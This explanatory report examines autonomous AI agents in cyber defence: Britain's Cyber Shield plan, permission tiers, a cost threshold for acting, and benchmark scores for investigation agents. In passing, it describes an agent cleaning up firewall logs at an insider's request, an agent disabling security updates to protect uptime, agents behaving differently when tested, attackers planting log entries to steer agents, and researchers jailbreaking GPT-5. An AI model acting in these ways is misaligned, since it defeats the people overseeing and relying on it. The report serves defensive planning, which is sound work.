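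The NCSC's reason is speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the agency's warning that "activities that once took weeks can now take minutes". Those activities are looking for vulnerabilities and scouting targets, which attackers mostly do before they break in. Faster reconnaissance is a stronger reason to find and fix flaws quickly than to let agents contain intrusions without approval, though the plan includes both.

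Red agents would look for weaknesses in a network, and blue agents would defend it in real time. The agents would be federated, so each would answer to the organisation that owns the network but could work with agents elsewhere. For example, if a water company's agent found a malicious web domain, it could warn agents at hospitals, which would block the domain. The agents would need a secure way to identify one another, or an attacker could send a false warning and get the hospitals to block a service they need. The NCSC also wants automated scanning of the country's internet addresses and automatic national blocking of known malicious domains.

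Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026). People would still decide what the agents may do, but in advance rather than case by case.

In July 2026 Cyber Shield was still a plan and a call for partners. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that national scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities does not. The NCSC acknowledged that parts of the plan need significant research progress and gave no timeline. It intends to start testing with government and critical sectors, and security companies have already questioned whether it can deliver. According to Conventus Law, agents would identify threats first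 and automate repairs later.

### What must be true for the argument to hold

The speed argument holds only if the attacker is slower than the agent but faster than the person who would approve its action, and if an alert fires early and gets attention. Even then, an organisation could shorten the approval delay by paying an analyst to work nights, so supporters have to show that this would cost too much or still be too slow.

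The agent also has to choose an action that stops the attacker. Suppose the first alert in the May intrusion had come from the cloud account, and the agent had taken the same three and a half minutes to detect the theft and reach a verdict. It would have been ready to disable the stolen cloud key at about 19:30:03. By then the attacker had already requested the login key for the other server, which they would use 27 seconds later. To prevent the theft, the agent would also have had to notice that request and cut off the server.

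Mistaken containment must also do less harm than the spread the agent prevents. Whether it does depends on how often the agent is wrong and what it shuts down. Finally, the attacker must not be able to steer the agent. Attackers write some of the log entries and files the agent reads, and could try to use them to make it shut down a healthy system.

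## The case for limiting an agent's authority by the harm it could do

The harm from a mistaken containment depends mostly on what the agent shuts down. Wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop costs the clerk an hour, while wrongly isolating the server that takes a shop's card payments stops the shop from selling. Many officials and practitioners therefore want to set an agent's authority action by action. They would let it search logs and investigate freely, but it could act alone only where an error would be small and easy to reverse, and a person would approve everything else.

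Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that he would let an agent gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval. He would give it less authority over actions that have wider effects, are harder to undo or change who has access to what. He accepts part of the argument for speed, because early detection achieves little if every response waits for a person to approve it. He would rather have people set the limits and approve the few decisions with serious consequences.

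Agents get more freedom to investigate because investigating doesn't change the systems they examine. A SOC mostly searches logs that it has copied to a separate platform, so a bad query wastes time but doesn't take a system such as payroll offline. Closing an alert, however, counts as an action.

### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports this view even though it is planning the agents of Cyber Shield. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained why on 21 September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems".

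Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon sees two differences between attack and defence. The first is that an attacker knows when a step has worked, because the exploit runs or the malware connects back to its operator. An agent can use that signal to work by trial and error. A defender often has no such signal. If the alerts stop after a firewall change, the attacker may have left, gone quiet, or never been there.

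The second difference is that an attacker usually loses little when an exploit fails, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off remote access for the whole staff. Chismon writes that to some board members, a botched defence that takes down the company's IT would look much like an attack. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

That conclusion goes further than his two reasons support, since firewalls already block traffic without anyone judging each connection. Chismon allows for this in practice. He proposes that organisations rate each defensive action on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and automate the least risky first, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. Disabling the payroll account, for instance, has a narrow reach and is easy to reverse, but payroll is critical, and the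 effect is hard to predict if nobody knows which other programs use the account.

In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disputes how freely attackers can use agents. An attacker's agent can scan the wrong target or expose its operator, who may then go to prison, while an engineer whose agent breaks the VPN faces an outage review or perhaps a lawsuit. Prison is little threat to a criminal in a country that won't prosecute, but Krell's advice doesn't depend on that threat. He wants organisations to approve whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, and to still require a person's approval for changes with broad or uncertain effects.

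Someone still has to show that a "low-risk" action is low-risk, which Chismon treats as an open research problem, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. For example, an agent could safely block every unfamiliar route into a network if it could first prove from the traffic logs that the organisation knows every route its clients use. Another question is whether AI can analyse a program and identify every network call the program could make. The NCSC has since announced a chapter on AI for its book of research problems.

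### The guidance from six agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre in May, applies the same principle to agents of every kind. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to widen their access and autonomy in stages. It recommends classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Under the guidance, a person must approve resetting a system or deleting critical records.

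The agencies' reason is that agents do unexpected things with whatever permissions they hold. In one scenario they invented, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. In another example, an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that some agents behave differently when tested, so a good test record is weaker evidence than it looks.

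Two parts of the guidance fit cyber defence badly. Security logs are often sensitive, so a strict reading would bar an agent from much of the investigation that this view would allow. The agencies also want an uncertain agent to stop and refer the matter to a person. That is safe for an agent that processes invoices, but in an intrusion the attacker carries on while the agent waits. The classification by impact, likelihood and reversibility leaves out the harm caused by this delay.

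### When acting is better than waiting

A simple calculation can include that harm. Suppose an agent has found signs of an intrusion and can either contain it now or wait for a person.

- p is the chance that the intrusion is real.
- L is the loss the organisation avoids by not waiting.
- C is the cost of the action if there was no intrusion.

If the agent acts at once, it saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. On average, acting is better when

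pL > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(L + C) > C, so the agent should act when

p > C / (C + L).

The formula leaves out the harm the action does in a real intrusion, on the assumption that a person would have ordered the same step a little later. L is smaller than the total damage of the attack because it covers only the damage that would happen between the agent's decision and the person's, and only if the action would prevent it.

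The figures below are invented, but they show how far the threshold moves.

| Action | C | L | Act alone when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Isolate a payment server | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | 33% |
| Isolate the same server when an analyst would answer within minutes | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% |
| Block only the server's connection to one unknown address | $5,000 | $600,000 | 0.8% |

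The third row shows the effect of paying someone to work nights, and the fourth shows the value of a smaller action. If p is 20%, isolating the server loses $200,000 on average (a $200,000 gain minus a $400,000 cost), while blocking the one connection gains $116,000, even though the attacker might have another way out. An agent should therefore compare all the actions available to it.

For actions that follow directly from an alert, p is the agent's precision. The triager in the earlier example, with ten real attack alerts among 100,000, had a precision of about 0.09%, too low to justify isolating even a laptop. If one alert in a hundred were a real attack, Zloof and colleagues' team of agents would reach a p of about 15%. Under the rule, it could then isolate laptops but not payment servers, assuming its results on one kind of flood attack carried over to other alerts.

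Practitioners tend to be much stricter than this. Slankamenac suggests that leaders accept a mistake in one or two percent of the agent's actions, which means a p of at least 98%. The formula gives a threshold that high only if a mistake costs 49 times as much as waiting. For the laptop, the formula allows up to 100 wrong isolations for every right one. A company whose staff lost their laptops that often would probably switch the agent off, and the $200 doesn't include the cost of that. The calculation leaves out other things too, most of which are reasons for more caution.

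### Where the calculation is weak

The agent can only estimate p, and its stated confidence means little until somebody has checked it against the outcomes of past cases. Thresholds near 1% are especially hard to check. If 1% of a certain kind of alert were real, a team would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no real attack in 300 of them. Consistently overestimating or underestimating p does harm, and a new detection rule or a change in the company's software can suddenly introduce such a bias. Uncertainty about p does no harm in itself, because the average outcome depends only on the average p.

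Some losses fall on people outside the organisation. The $500,000 for the payment server may cover the shop's lost sales but not the harm to its customers, some of whom can't pay for medicine. Adding $1 million for that harm would raise the threshold from 33% to 60%. Counting the harm to the same customers if an attacker stole their card details would lower it again. The organisation that sets the threshold has little reason to count either harm. The problem grows between countries, because automatic blocking or rerouting in one place can cut off a service in another. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that the rules by which states hold one another responsible assume that a person intended the act. Donald McFarlane, a board member at the security company Xcape, argues in Global Security Mag that an operator who gives an agent powerful credentials and too little supervision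 should be liable for negligence. That liability would give the organisation a reason to count the harm to others.

The formula also treats every decision as separate. Suppose a faulty software update makes 5,000 laptops behave oddly on the same morning, and agents put the chance of an intrusion at 2% for each. That is above the 1% threshold, so they isolate them all. Agents that look at one laptop at a time cannot see that the alerts have one cause, which means that either all the laptops are compromised or none is. If none is, the company has lost a working day, which might cost $10 million, compared with $1 million for 5,000 separate mistakes. With L at $100 million, the threshold for the combined decision is about 9%, so the agents should have waited.

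Finally, an attacker can raise p by planting log entries, and the lower the threshold for acting, the less planted evidence is needed. The agent should therefore give more weight to records that an intruder could not have written, such as those of a separate sign-in service. Evidence is still needed on how easily attackers mislead agents in practice.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest known mistake by an automatic security system, which did not involve an AI agent, shows how much harm many simultaneous errors can do. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small update to the data that its security software uses to recognise attacks. One part of the software was built to take 21 values but received 20, and it then read memory it should not have read. Because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

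CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million machines by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike had treated this kind of update as routine. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the software until others had tried them, but that setting did not cover the recognition data. The company's automatic check had a fault and passed the bad file. CrowdStrike then sent the file to every machine that was online without first testing it on a small group, a step it later promised to add.

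Reversing the change at its source didn't repair the damage. Machines that crashed on starting often couldn't stay up long enough to download the corrected file, so technicians had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Nearly a week later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the affected software was running again.

An agent that isolates computers could make the same kind of mistake. If it cuts a machine off from everything, including the server that would send the order to reconnect, somebody has to go to the machine and reconnect it in person.

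### Keeping mistakes small

Engineers who take this view try to lower C, or to cap the total loss the agents can cause. They start with permission tiers, which sort actions by their consequences. A scheme for the shop might look like this.

| Tier | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Search logs, look up an account | The agent |
| Small and reversible | Isolate one laptop, block one known malicious domain | The agent, and a person can reverse it |
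| Wide or costly | Disable an administrator's account, isolate the payment server | A person, before the agent acts |
| Forbidden | Alter the logs, change its own permissions | Nobody can get the agent to do it |

According to DIGIT, interim advice published by the NCSC in August 2026 names three arrangements: approval before action, supervision during action, and no human review. These correspond to the third, second and first tiers here. The six agencies would also require several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to agree as well when the stakes are high. A second agent helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

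The limits have to be in the permissions, because an agent can disregard an instruction in its prompt. Slankamenac says an agent will probably comply with a prompt that forbids disabling administrators' accounts without approval. If the rule matters, the software should refuse the call until somebody has approved it. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, the agencies also suggest splitting the roles, for instance between a "Reader" and an "Actuator", so that the agent that reads text an attacker may have written can't isolate anything itself.

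Narrow credentials enforce the tiers. In August, the NCSC advised giving each agent its own identity, only the access its task needs, and credentials that soon expire, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An agent might receive a key that can isolate one named laptop and expires after ten minutes. Software should check the permission on every call, because if it checks only when the agent starts, an attacker who takes control later can use the permission approved at the start.

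Time limits do the same for the actions themselves. If the $500,000 cost of isolating the payment server assumes five hours offline, ending the isolation after half an hour cuts the cost to $50,000 and the threshold from 33% to about 5%. This works only if an analyst decides within the half hour. Otherwise the server comes back online, and the attacker may regain access.

Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state. The software has to record that state before it changes anything, and staff have to test the restoration process, as Krell recommends. Even a successful rollback does not recover the sales the shop lost in the meantime.

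Rate limits cap the total harm agents can do in a given time. If the agents may isolate no more than five laptops an hour without asking, a wrong pattern can cost about $1,000 an hour, and almost all of the 5,000 laptops would have stayed online until a person looked. The limit has to apply to all the agents together, because twenty agents with a limit of five each can isolate a hundred laptops an hour. An attacker could exploit the limit by setting off five false alarms and then spreading while the agents wait.

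The stop control is for errors that get past the other limits. In August the NCSC advised that organisations should be able to halt agents at once, if necessary by cutting their network access and their connection to the model. In May it had advised deciding beforehand who may do this, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. Stopping the agents does not undo their work, so somebody also needs a list of every machine they have isolated.

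Large actions still take time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, writes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He recommends reducing what an attacker can reach in that hour by removing services, old credentials and supplier connections that nobody can justify. The NCSC gave similar advice on 24 November 2026, after criminals had adopted tools that run attacks with teams of agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it expects AI-based defence to become the best answer in time but wants organisations to put basic security first while those programmes mature.

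## The case against relying on AI agents for defence

Some critics doubt that agents deserve the money and trust they now receive, at least until organisations have done more ordinary security work. Many of them spoke up in July 2026, when the NCSC published its plan for Cyber Shield. Few oppose agents entirely. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout calls the plan "directionally right" but says AI cannot make up for unpatched systems or for not knowing which machines an organisation has.

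### Old weaknesses

Michael Jepson heads penetration testing at CybaVerse, where his team breaks into clients' systems with their permission. He told Computer Weekly that he commonly finds weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor login and bad configuration, though his industry tends to blame outdated software. He says an agent looking for technical flaws would miss many of these weaknesses.

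According to NCSC figures reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services. The NCSC also saw attackers using AI, but never for a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

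Krell, the Suzu Labs director who wants organisations to approve low-risk actions in advance, makes a harsher version of the argument in CPO Magazine's *"Cyber Shield," Britain's Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project*. He cites the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of the government's IT is legacy technology. He also cites a study of critical infrastructure which found that the routers and switches between office networks and industrial equipment often went unpatched because neither team thought it owned them. An agent can't fix a machine that nobody knows exists, and can't monitor it either, because the machine sends no logs.

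Jepson, Krell and Ferguson all work for security companies, and CybaVerse sells tests that find weak passwords. The NCSC has the opposite interest because it is building Cyber Shield, but it largely agrees with them. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in June that far too many significant incidents happen because the fundamentals are missing, according to Computer Weekly. Chismon warned in September that organisations cannot simply wait for agents to arrive and protect them, ITPro reported.

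This argument supports fixing the basics more strongly than it counts against agents. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password still has to look around and reach other machines, which can raise alerts. Unread alerts are also a basic weakness, and a triage agent can address it. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. None of these attacks used a new vulnerability, so patching would have stopped many of them. But the attackers were faster and more persistent, at low cost, so an organisation that takes months to patch needs people or agents to keep watch in the meantime.

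SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) replies that today's weaknesses already have solutions, while Cyber Shield is for future threats that don't. This is only a partial answer, because the same staff and budgets often have to cover both.

Agents might also do some of the repairs. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists system hardening among the uses of AI for defenders. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the NCSC used AI to search government code in a pilot called Project DROMOS and found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities. Somebody still has to check and fix them, and old machines that have such faults will still need replacing. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in July what would happen to such findings. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks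 are coming for UK firms* reports that by November the government had announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities.

The 88% figure can't show how much to spend on agents, because it records how attackers got in, not whether anyone could have stopped them afterwards. Investigators could review the 337 incidents the NCSC helped with that year and check whether an alert fired, whether anybody read it, and how long the attacker then took to do damage. If most incidents raised an alert that sat unread, agents or extra analysts would probably have helped. If most raised none, the money should go to patching, passwords and logging first.

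### One model call or a loop

Ruslan Tolkachev accepts that a model can help with alerts but doesn't think it should choose what to look up. In Explain Analyze's *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent*, he proposes that engineers decide in advance which queries each kind of alert needs. A program runs all the queries at once, and a single model call summarises the results. The person on duty gets the summary with the raw results attached.

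Tolkachev writes about database faults rather than attacks. In his example, an agent investigates a slow checkout page and blames the latest software release, but the real cause is a database session that has been stuck open for 18 hours. More data would not have helped the agent, which had already fetched the record of that session but picked the release because it was the most obvious recent change. The engineer trusted the agent's summary and spent 20 of the incident's 23 minutes on the wrong fix.

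His design would handle the payroll account's 2 a.m. read with six queries, looking up who owns the account, any planned changes, its last thirty days of activity, who owns the network address, other logins from that address, and what the account did next. Suppose each query takes four seconds, each model call takes five seconds, the alert and its instructions total 1,000 tokens, and each query result is also 1,000 tokens. An agent has to read everything so far each time it chooses the next step.

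| | Fixed pipeline | Agent, one query at a time | Agent, three queries at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Model calls | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Tokens read | 7,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 |
| Time | 9 s | 59 s | 23 s |

The one-query agent reads four times as much as the pipeline and takes more than six times as long. It makes up some of the difference if it can stop early. If its first query finds a ticket for a rescheduled backup, it needs only two model calls, 3,000 tokens and 14 seconds, whereas the pipeline always runs all six queries.

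Fifty seconds matter little if the alert then waits 37 minutes for an analyst. The difference in cost is modest. Tsegai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to run a single-pass agent, limited to three queries, and a team of agents called AIDA on the same alerts. The single pass used 5,075 tokens per alert and cost about 1.6 cents, while AIDA used 33,942 tokens and cost about 11 cents. At 4,500 alerts a day, AIDA would cost about $420 a day more, or roughly $150,000 a year. AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts and the single pass missed 40%, so the extra cost is easy to justify if that advantage holds in a real queue.

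However, neither of these is Tolkachev's design, because the model chose the queries even in the single pass. The cheapest system that *CORTEX* was compared with made no queries. A fair test would give one model call the results of a well-chosen set of queries, and neither study did that.

Predictability is a better reason than speed to prefer the pipeline. It runs the same queries for the same kind of alert. If it misses something, an engineer can add a query, and a colleague can review it before it goes live. With an agent, the engineer can only reword the instructions and hope the model follows them next time. Tolkachev concedes that the pipeline is no safer than an agent from text that an attacker plants in the logs.

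Like a playbook, the pipeline does worse when one result should lead to another question. If the fifth query turns up an administrator's login from the same address, the pipeline can check what that administrator did next only if its author thought of it. For an unfamiliar incident, Tolkachev would give the person on duty the raw alert with no summary. That works for a skilled engineer who is already awake and has one problem to solve. But a security team with 4,500 alerts a day needs most of them closed without a person reading the results, and his design does not attempt this.

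Queries also go out of date. If somebody renames a column in a log, a query may return nothing, and the summary loses information without any visible error. Tolkachev's remedy is to name one engineer as the owner of each set of queries and to check regularly for queries that keep returning nothing.

Some designs combine choices made by models with fixed steps. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) lets models choose some of their actions within a more defined pipeline. The evidence agents in CORTEX also apply fixed tests.

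Tolkachev suggests settling the matter by replaying a quarter's important alerts through both the agent and the pipeline, and counting how often each names a cause that the data rules out and how often each invents a fact. A security team should also count missed attacks, separately for the kinds of alert that the pipeline's author planned for and for all other kinds. If the agent does better only on the other kinds, the team could run the pipeline first and call the agent when the pipeline has no suitable queries.

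### Which agent made the call

When a team of agents closes an alert by mistake, the error is harder to trace than one made by a single model call, because several agents contributed to the verdict. D3 Security's *5 Architectural Flaws In Agentic AI SOC Platforms* (2026) argues that each agent keeps its own log, so somebody has to piece the case together when a regulator asks who decided what. Reporting deadlines can be short; the EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours. D3 also argues that if one agent invents a detail, later agents treat it as fact.

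D3 sells a rival product with one reasoning engine, so it has a reason to find fault with teams of agents. Its diagram shows only about 21% of the original context surviving three handovers, but gives no source for the figure. D3 also claims that delays between agents become the bottleneck at 4,000 alerts a day. But AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert, so one copy could process 4,000 alerts in about 14 hours, and a company can run several copies.

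The worry about errors has better support. Tsegai and colleagues cite research from outside security on teams of models, which found that an early error spreads through the information the agents share. With this in mind, they designed AIDA to keep all the agents' evidence, proposed verdicts and objections in one ledger, in the order they occur, where no agent can overwrite an entry. A plain program, not a model, queries the SIEM and records whether a query failed or found nothing. A reviewing agent then checks whether the facts behind a proposed verdict appear in the ledger.

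So designers can avoid scattered logs. If AIDA wrongly closed the payroll alert, the ledger might show that the investigating agent had relied on a change ticket for a different server. But it would not show who was responsible, which could be the manager who let agents close such alerts, the engineer who wrote their instructions, or the company that trained the model. The same problem arises with a single model call. Ferguson wants clear accountability for automated decisions, and an organisation could provide it by naming a person responsible for each kind of alert that agents may close, much as Tolkachev names an owner for each set of queries.

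Tsegai and colleagues have not yet studied how analysts use the ledger. A simple experiment would give analysts wrongly closed cases, some with a ledger, some with separate logs and some from a single model call, and time how long they take to find the first wrong step. If the ledger cases take about as long as the single-call cases, D3's objection applies to poor record-keeping rather than to the use of teams.

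### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many agents run on models hosted by a provider, which can change the price, the rules or the model itself. Aybars Tuncdogan's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists vendor policy, pricing, safety rules and export controls as things that could affect access to tools that find vulnerabilities. A security team that can't read its alerts without a hosted model has the same problem. Safety rules can also lead a model to refuse a defender's request, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

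Providers already decide who gets their strongest models. When the NCSC announced Cyber Shield, Anthropic was still restricting the full version of its Mythos model to private testing, according to CPO Magazine. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that public bodies may struggle to keep paying for AI on this scale.

Tuncdogan still expects defenders to need these tools, and he proposes that Britain use them through a platform it controls, which can switch between models. The platform would send less sensitive work to the best commercial model and keep secret material on open-source or British models that run locally.

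Tsegai and colleagues offer some evidence that local models can do the work. They ran AIDA on Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. On 300 alerts, 54 of them from an attack, it reached an F1 of 0.952, the same as GPT-4.1. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, could stop releasing new versions but could not take back copies already downloaded.

Four other open-weight models did much worse, with F1 scores from 0.098 to 0.777. GPT-OSS 120B scored only 0.717, despite having about thirteen times as many parameters as the Qwen model. A team therefore can't count on swapping in another model in an emergency. It has to find a suitable one beforehand and pay for the hardware and staff to run it. Also, all 300 alerts came from one recorded attack.

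Having many suppliers of agents doesn't remove the dependence on model providers. According to techUK, the NCSC plans to provide the platform for Cyber Shield, while security companies and the open-source community build the agents. Ten companies' agents could still rely on the same model, and an outage at its provider would then stop all ten.

An organisation can measure its dependence on a hosted model with a drill. It switches the model off for a day, runs the local replacement on the same queue, and afterwards compares the attack alerts that each one missed. If the replacement misses only a few more, the organisation can manage without the supplier. If the queue goes unread because the organisation no longer employs enough analysts to take over, the case against relying on agents is strong.

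## How accurately agents investigate intrusions

How much an organisation should let agents do, and how far it should rely on them, depends largely on how often they are right. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and published scores vary widely. In some tests, the best models correctly answer more than 80% of the questions about an attack. In an April 2026 test where models had to find the attack by themselves in a large set of logs, the best model reported fewer than 4% of the malicious events.

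### Answering questions about a known attack

Trainee analysts practise on recorded incidents that come with a list of questions. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) turned 25 of these exercises, with 229 questions in total, into a benchmark called SIABench. An agent gets a Linux machine with analysis tools and the evidence from one incident, such as a capture of network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and answers the questions one at a time.

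The original questions often revealed part of the answer. For example, one question was which address had carried out a port scan, where an attacker probes a machine for open services. The researchers changed it to whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. They also renamed files and removed company names, because a model might recognise the exercises, whose solutions are on the web.

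They tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner and three sizes of Llama 3.1. For three of them, the table gives the share of questions each answered correctly, averaged over the incidents of each type.

| Type of evidence | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
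| Memory copies and disk images | 60 | 79% | 76% | 57% |
| Malicious files and code | 46 | 74% | 76% | 59% |
| Network traffic | 87 | 88% | 88% | 51% |
| Phishing emails, server logs and similar | 36 | 84% | 80% | 73% |
| All types | 229 | 82% | 81% | 58% |

The smallest Llama model scored only 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored about 86% on the easy memory cases, but only 33% and 27%, respectively, on the one hard case.

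Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. Each incident has about nine questions, and Claude answered 82% of all questions correctly, so it would have solved about four incidents completely if its mistakes were independent. It solved twice as many, so its mistakes probably cluster in certain incidents. One reason, according to Jajodia and colleagues, is that an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer the later questions about that PDF.

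The two newest models failed mainly because of those dependent questions and badly written commands. Older models also stopped too early. A weak model might attribute a port scan to whichever address sent the most traffic, while a stronger one looked for the pattern that a scan leaves. On 63% of the questions, the smallest Llama model repeated the same commands until it ran out of turns.

GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 gave up on fewer than 1%, answered 15% wrongly and ran out of turns on 4%. GPT-5 is clearly the better investigator, but most of its failures are wrong answers, which an analyst will find harder to spot than questions it gave up on.

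To measure consistency, the researchers ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task with identical settings. The scores varied fairly little, though GPT-4o's varied more on the medium and hard tasks. The models didn't always choose the same commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the result. The researchers report no repeated runs for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 treated some of the work as a policy violation, so they had to use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules, which would be a poor basis for a security team's process.

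### Newer models and remembered answers

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested newer models in July 2026 on Boss of the SOC, a public competition from the log-search company Splunk. The agent searches a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. It earns points for correct answers and loses some each time a wrong answer reveals a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, two versions of one OpenAI model, with 92.1% and 91.4%. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4%.

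The competition dates from 2017, and its answers have been public for years. Kassianik and colleagues therefore also gave the models the questions without logs or tools. In another run without logs, they added the official answers to earlier questions. The agents in the main test had received such answers with 23 of the 31 questions.

| Model | Question only | With earlier answers | With logs, tools and earlier answers |
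|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |

Opus and Sol got half the points without seeing any evidence, probably because the answers were in their training data. Their full scores therefore show little about how well they investigate. The scores of Terra and Fable are more informative, because these models did badly without the logs. Even so, a model might remember an answer but not give it until it has found support.

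SIABench has a milder version of this problem. To check for it, Jajodia and colleagues ran older models on seven exercises published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of those questions and GPT-4o 37%, compared with 69% and 51% on the benchmark's own network cases. Claude still scored higher than GPT-4o, which the researchers take as a sign that memory had little influence. But both scores fell, so memory may have helped somewhat, although the new exercises may also have been harder.

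Kassianik and colleagues also reran the GPT-5.6 models around 23 July, after OpenAI verified their account. All the models scored 12 to 14 points lower, with Sol falling from 91.4% to 78.8%. The researchers can't tell whether the account, a change at the provider or something else caused the drop. It is more than twice the gap between Opus and Fable, so a security team that relies on a hosted model should repeat its own tests regularly.

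Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. It made 4,938 tool calls at the higher limit, compared with 309 for Fable. Kassianik and colleagues explain that an agent often spends the extra money on more searches after it has missed the key field in the logs.

### Following a trail through many logs

Wu, Velazco and colleagues, a team largely from Microsoft, built *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) by simulating eight attacks on a fictional company and keeping 57 tables of its cloud logs. Each question gives the agent one alert and a few related details, then asks for something several steps away. For example, a question might start from a phishing email and ask which address later used the stolen account. The agent has to work out which tables to search and write the database queries.

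Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score on 589 test questions, 0.606 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o scored 0.293. Progress has been quick. The best score in an earlier edition of the test was 0.368, as quoted in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne.

That review also covers CyberSOCEval, a benchmark from Meta that requires no searching. The model reads either a record of what a malicious program did or a report on an attacker, then answers multiple-choice questions. Scores ranged from the teens to the high twenties, in percent, on the malware questions and from about 43% to 53% on the report questions. Reasoning at length before answering helped models less than it does in mathematics or coding.

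### Telling attacks from false alarms

The other part of SIABench has 135 network alerts, 55 of them from real attacks. The agent gets each alert with a capture of about 10,000 packets and decides whether the alert came from a real attack. Jajodia and colleagues ran only four models on this part.

| Model | Real attacks missed (of 55) | False alarms escalated (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 7 |
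| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 80 alerts are too few to show that its error rate is very low. A model that wrongly escalated 3.7% of harmless alerts would have about a 5% chance of getting all 80 right. At 4,500 alerts a day, it would wrongly escalate about 170.

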